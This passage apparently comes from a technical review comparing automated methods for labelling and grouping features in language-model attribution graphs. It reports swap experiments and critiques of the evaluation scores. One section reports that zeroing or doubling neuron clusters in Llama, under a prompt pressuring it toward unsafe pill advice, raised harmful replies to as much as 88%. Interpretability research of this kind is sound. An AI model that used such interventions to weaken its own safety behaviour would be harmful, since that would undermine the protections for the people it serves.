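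Cross-layer transcoders add another difficulty. Their features have a separate vector for each layer they write to, but an NLA reads only the layer it was trained on. A feature from layer 5 that writes to layers 5 to 18 has 14 vectors, and an NLA for layer 12 could describe one of them. That description would cover part of what the feature writes, but not what activates it.

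## Can whole attribution graphs be labelled automatically?

Even when every feature has a good label, someone has to sort several hundred features into a few supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't automate this satisfactorily in 2025, but three systems have since done so for simple factual questions. On those questions, they usually recover the intermediate step. They do worse when the middle of the computation is more abstract, and some of their scores stay high even when the labels explain little.

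The systems differ mainly in how they group features. One groups features that respond to the same words in specially written sentences. Another groups neurons that depend on the same words of the prompt and favour the same answers. The third compares written descriptions of the features.

### Features that respond alike to test sentences

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, test features on short sentences called probes. Their method dates from November 2025 and uses a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B. It has five steps:

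1. Build the graph for a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and keep the features with the most influence on the output.
2. Have a language model list the concepts that the graph should contain and write four or five probes about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
3. Record each feature's activation on every token of every probe.
4. Sort the features into classes with fixed rules.
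5. Name each feature after a word in the probes, and merge features that share a class and a name.

There are four classes:

| Class | Behaviour on the probes | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | Strongest on one word, the same in at least 80% of the probes | Texas |
| Say X | Strongest on words like "is" or "the", and in layer 7 or above | Say (Austin) |
| Relationship | Active across much of the probe, with no clear peak | (containing) related |
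| Semantic concept | Strongest on several related words | Hopper |

The software tries the rules in this order, so the last class collects most of the features left over from the others. In that respect, it resembles Ameisen and colleagues' abstract features, and Birardi and Paulo consider it typical of middle layers. Features in this class still get one-word names. One feature, labelled "Hopper," comes from a graph about the painting *Nighthawks* and is most active on the name of its painter, Edward Hopper. It is about half as active on "paintings" in a sentence that names no artist. "Painters and paintings" would probably be a better label.

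The probes reveal things that the original prompt can't. In the Dallas prompt, one feature is active only on "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. Across the probes, it is also active on "the" and "as", and by far most strongly on "the" just before "capital". The method therefore names it "Say (capital)". However, the feature is also active on "is" before "Austin", so it may promote the names of capitals as well as the word "capital".

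The method takes its names from the probes, so it can't express a role that no single word in the probes describes, such as continuing an acronym. It also depends on a language model predicting which concepts will be relevant. The rules are fixed, though, so a researcher can trace every name to a particular threshold. Birardi and Paulo adjusted those thresholds by hand on pilot examples and didn't measure how much the results depend on them.

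### Swapping one group for another

Birardi and Paulo tested their groups with swaps like the one that replaced Texas with California. They suppressed the groups for one item, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model's continuation contained the start of the new answer. Attention could change during these tests, so the results include effects that attribution graphs leave out.

The Dallas graph has a public set of feature groups made by hand, which can be compared with the automatic groups. The automatic method put 458 features into eight groups, while the human annotators put 21 into five. In swaps from each of the other 49 states to Texas, the automatic groups produced "Austin" 40 times and the human groups 38 times. Random features never did so, and amplifying the most influential features, whatever their labels, did so at most six times.

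They then ran swaps for four kinds of question:

| Question | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These figures come from a lenient test of the labelled groups. Each question involves three concepts, such as the city, the state and the capital, and a swap counts as a success if any of the seven combinations of them works at any of several strengths. Changing all three at the standard strength succeeded for only 31.5% of the state capitals and 5.6% of the books. However, the random features also had several attempts, and the gap between them and the labelled groups is too wide for the extra attempts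 to explain.

The results for single concepts show how well the groups in the middle of each path work:

| Question | Input alone | Intermediate alone | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 8.3% | 24.1% | 19.8% |
| Books | 8.9% | 63.3% | 10.0% |
| Products | 0.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Paintings | 3.3% | 1.1% | 6.7% |

On average, intermediate concepts steer the model best on their own, as Birardi and Paulo conclude, but this is mostly because of the results for books. The answer groups did better for products and paintings.

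One failed swap shows how a label can mislead. The researchers tried to change the answer from the founder of Microsoft to the founder of Oculus, which makes virtual-reality headsets, by amplifying the "company" groups. But the model favoured "Rift", an Oculus headset. The researchers suggest that these groups represent the product more than the company.

For three of the four kinds of question, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, without leading to any particular new answer. This is another reason to trust a successful swap more than a drop in the original answer.

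### Neurons with the same inputs and effects

*ADAG* groups the model's own neurons. It argues that activating examples and logit effects are too local to describe a neuron's role, because both focus on the token where the neuron is active. It tests this on 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The eight preceding tokens account for most of what activates a neuron only in the first three layers. In later layers, neurons depend increasingly on more distant text, so the token highlighted in an activating example explains less about why they are active.

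The system therefore describes each neuron with an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers for each prompt. The first list measures how much each token of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation $m$, and the second how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{output}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial m}$$

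Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $z_j$ is the logit of candidate $j$. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation raises the logit of "Austin" by 0.5, its contribution to "Austin" is 1. These measurements include effects through other neurons, so they avoid the main weakness of logit effects in the middle layers.

To compare two neurons, the system calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists, $a$, and of their output lists, $c$. It replaces negative values with zero and combines the two as a harmonic mean:

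$$s = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

If $a$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.1, then $s$ is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons therefore need to be similar on both measures to end up in the same cluster. The system averages $s$ over all the prompts where both neurons matter, then divides the neurons into as many clusters as the researchers choose. With 64 clusters on questions about state capitals, it almost never grouped neurons with entirely opposite effects on the output. With a standard clustering method, about 10% of the pairs within clusters had entirely opposite effects.

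Language models then write descriptions of each cluster's inputs and outputs, and the system keeps those with the best simulation scores (the correlation between predicted and real values). Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the two descriptions into a label of one to three words.

The researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question. For inputs, the average correlation was 0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the language model. For outputs, it was 0.648 for the expert and 0.812 for the model. However, the model had an advantage because the system chose the best of its 20 attempts using the same score. The comparison shows that the model can write useful descriptions, but not that its typical description is as good as an expert's.

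The short labels are less dependable. *ADAG* lists two sets of labels for the capital-city clusters, and one cluster is "Los Angeles California" in the first set and "state tokens" in the second. A reader would think the cluster represents a particular place from the first label, but a general type of answer from the second.

Attribution profiles also make it hard to separate successive steps. A neuron for Dallas and a later neuron for Texas may both depend on the word "Dallas" and both favour "Austin". Their profiles would be almost identical even if one neuron activates the other. This may be why the system produced a single "Dallas Texas" cluster instead of separate clusters for the city and state. Including other Texan cities could help separate them, because the Texas neuron would respond to all of those cities and the Dallas neuron to only one.

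### Labels that predict the wrong effect

*ADAG* also tested a more practical problem, using about 150 versions of a prompt that pressures Llama into giving unsafe advice about pills. It divided the important neurons into 20 clusters, then set each cluster's activation to zero or doubled it on the original prompt, and had a language model judge 50 replies. Without any changes, 28% of the replies were harmful.

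| Label of the cluster | Harmful replies, set to zero | Harmful replies, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| "safety refusal trigger" | 28% | 66% |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | 56% | 38% |

The margins of error are about six points. Removing the cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" made harmful replies much more common, as its label suggests. The next two clusters did not fit their labels, since removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful replies and doubling "safety refusal trigger" made them more than twice as common. Removing the cluster for "unsafe" framing also made harmful advice more common.

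A likely reason is that the profiles cover only the first token of the reply. A cluster might favour a word that often begins a refusal, yet have a different effect on the advice that follows. The interventions also made some replies incoherent, including 24% of those with "safety refusal trigger" doubled. The system still found clusters with a large effect on the model's behaviour, which is useful, but several of the effects were the opposite of what the labels suggested.

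### Features with similar descriptions

Patel and colleagues use the simplest method, in which GPT-5 mini describes each feature and then sorts the descriptions into groups. They tested it mainly on Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders.

For each feature, the model receives five activating examples, the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most, and the prompt used to produce the graph. Its instructions divide features into input, output and "abstract/middle" features. For the last class, the model has to describe the kind of text, the situation or the feature's role, and the instructions include a note that the highlighted words often aren't enough. Only this one of the three systems has a separate class for abstract features in Ameisen and colleagues' sense.

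Other instructions may make the labels for this class worse. Labels can be at most five words long, and the model is told to mention a specific name that recurs in the examples even if most of them don't contain it. The second rule helps with a feature for Texas, but it could also put "Texas" in the description of a feature for legal disputes that happened to have two examples about Texas.

The model then groups the descriptions in three passes:

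1. It reads the 50 most influential features and proposes groups.
2. It assigns the remaining features to those groups in batches of 50, leaves them ungrouped or occasionally creates a new group.
3. It merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and removes groups that seem irrelevant.

Each pass also takes the prompt and the three most likely next tokens as input. Labelling costs about \$0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and \$0.60 for one of about 585.

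To keep diagrams readable, the instructions for the first pass forbid groups for sentence structure, capitalisation or the beginnings of words. This removes a lot of clutter, but it could remove features that matter. In the acronym graph, for example, the model might classify "at the start of acronym" as a pattern of capitalisation and leave it out. Several of the researchers' test prompts involve grammar, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which continues with "are". The general instructions allow exceptions for prompts like these, but the first-pass instructions forbid such groups "under any circumstances".

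### An easy intermediate step

The pipeline's best result is on 100 questions about capital cities, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained features for the state or country, but the pipeline didn't group them. In the third, the pruned graph contained no such features.

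A state or country is about the easiest intermediate step to name, because its features often both respond to the name and promote it. For example, one Texas feature promotes "Texas", "TX" and "Texan". The instructions also favour specific places and use states as examples. The result shows that the pipeline can find a hidden step with a common name, but it is little evidence of whether the pipeline can find a step such as "the opposite of the adjective".

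The labelling model is given the prompt and the likely answer, so it could infer that Texas belongs in the graph without any evidence from the features. Patel and colleagues therefore changed the activations of the groups the pipeline found. Removing a group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it, even on questions the model first got wrong. The increase is better evidence than the decrease, because random features can easily suppress an answer. Swapping Texas for another state would have been a stricter test of the labels.

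They also ran the pipeline on the model's neurons for the same questions. It grouped 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features, and they suggest that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. Graph size may explain part of the difference. The neuron graphs had about 148 units and the transcoder graphs about 45, and less influential units are more likely to be irrelevant. On a different set of prompts, with about 585 transcoder features per graph, the pipeline grouped about 35% of the features.

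Automatic labelling also makes it practical to search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate them, and reviewed ten by hand, of which two seemed interesting. One was for a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". The graph had groups for rivers and streams, although the text didn't mention water, and the model later named the Flathead River. The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for part of a river, so the river features might just help to predict "Fork". Suppressing those features and checking which words change would help to distinguish the two explanations.

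### What the group scores measure

Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with human ones on 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had published. For every group, a language model described each feature and then condensed those descriptions into one for the whole group. A judge took two tests:

- **Feature detection.** The judge reads the group's description and ten feature descriptions, and picks the one that belongs to the group.
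- **Text detection.** The judge reads the group's description and ten text excerpts, and picks the five that activate features in the group.

In both tests, the wrong options come from features in the same graph that belong to no group.

| Groups | Features grouped | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
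| Automatic, top 200 features | 88.5 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups clearly do better than the human groups on feature detection and about equally well on text detection. The ranking on feature detection stayed the same with judges from Google and Anthropic, so it doesn't depend on GPT-5 mini judging its own work. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored slightly higher on text detection, at 72.0% compared with 70.9%.

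Feature detection favours the automatic groups because it compares descriptions written by a language model, and a language model used those descriptions to form the groups. Human annotators also consider edges and the features' roles in the prompt, so they might reasonably group three features whose descriptions look different, and that group would score poorly. Even random groups score twice as well as guessing, probably because the group's description already draws on the description that the judge has to find.

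Drawing the wrong options from ungrouped features also puts human groups at a disadvantage. Suppose a graph has 585 features, 20 of them about Texas, and an annotator groups 34 features, including five about Texas. The other 15 Texas features are among the 551 left ungrouped. Nine wrong options drawn at random from those 551 would include at least one Texas feature about 22% of the time, and the judge could reasonably choose it. When the pipeline processes every feature, it should already have put most of the Texas features in the right group. This probably explains much of the jump from 81.9% with the top 200 features to 93.4% with all of them.

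The test compares ways of grouping features. It doesn't measure the quality of human labels, because a language model wrote the descriptions for the human-made groups too. Text detection is the fairer measure of the groupings, and it shows little difference between them.

A group can also get full marks with a false label. Suppose the model describes a "_6 + _9" feature as "sums ending in 5" and groups it with features that really do represent such sums. The group's description will also be "sums ending in 5", so the judge will easily match it to the feature's description, and the mistake will make the group look more coherent. Text detection would probably miss this mistake too, because although it uses real excerpts, it has the same weakness as detection for single features.

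### Arithmetic without a mechanism

Patel and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied their pipeline to about 200 addition prompts. The labels included "plus sign", "digit tokens" and "year digits". They had a language model sort all 1,885 groups by name:

| Type of name | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt | 1,228 | 65% |
| Say a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the calculation | 12 | 1% |
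| Other | 103 | 5% |

These groups still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection in a sample of 20 graphs. The researchers conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything meaningful about the computation.

The pipeline may not be the only cause. The known pathways for adding numbers were found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gemma-2-2B may not have the same ones. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, so after "60+90=" it only has to predict "1". Still, names such as "year digits" are likely when a model labels features from ordinary text excerpts. Such excerpts also misled Ameisen and colleagues when they labelled addition features by hand.

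*ADAG* got more informative labels from a run on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 18+24, the cluster labels included "sums near 42" and "correct even operand sums". The units and the model were also different, but the change in evidence probably mattered more, because the system built its profiles from the sums themselves.

Even these labels are incomplete. A plot of all the sums shows that the "sums near 42" cluster is also active for sums near 140. When the researchers removed this cluster, the model still gave 42 a probability of 93.8%. Removing any one cluster, or doubling its activation, never changed the top answer. Some smaller effects fit the labels. For example, removing the "correct even operand sums" cluster slightly raised the probability of the odd numbers 41 and 43. Each cluster may contribute a little to the answer, with the others compensating when one is missing.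 In that case, testing clusters one at a time can't confirm most of the labels.

### Evidence that the systems don't use

All three systems start from an attribution graph, but they ignore much of its structure when they name and group its parts:

| | Evidence for names | Use of layers | Use of edges between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | Activations on a few probes | In two of the rules | None |
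| *ADAG* | Contributions from prompt tokens and to likely next tokens | None | None |
| Patel and colleagues | Text excerpts, promoted and suppressed tokens | None | None |

Edges matter most for features that are hard to describe from examples, like the "_6 + _9" feature that Ameisen and colleagues mistook for a sum feature. The attribution profiles in *ADAG* include the effects of a neuron's connections on the final answer, but not which neurons those effects pass through. Patel and colleagues also ignore where in the prompt a feature is active, so their pipeline can't use position to distinguish a feature that recognises a city from one that prepares the answer at the last token.

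Because the graphs freeze attention, a "correct answer" feature may also seem unimportant, and a system could discard it before trying to name it.

One advantage of ignoring edges when naming features is that researchers can then use the edges to check the names.
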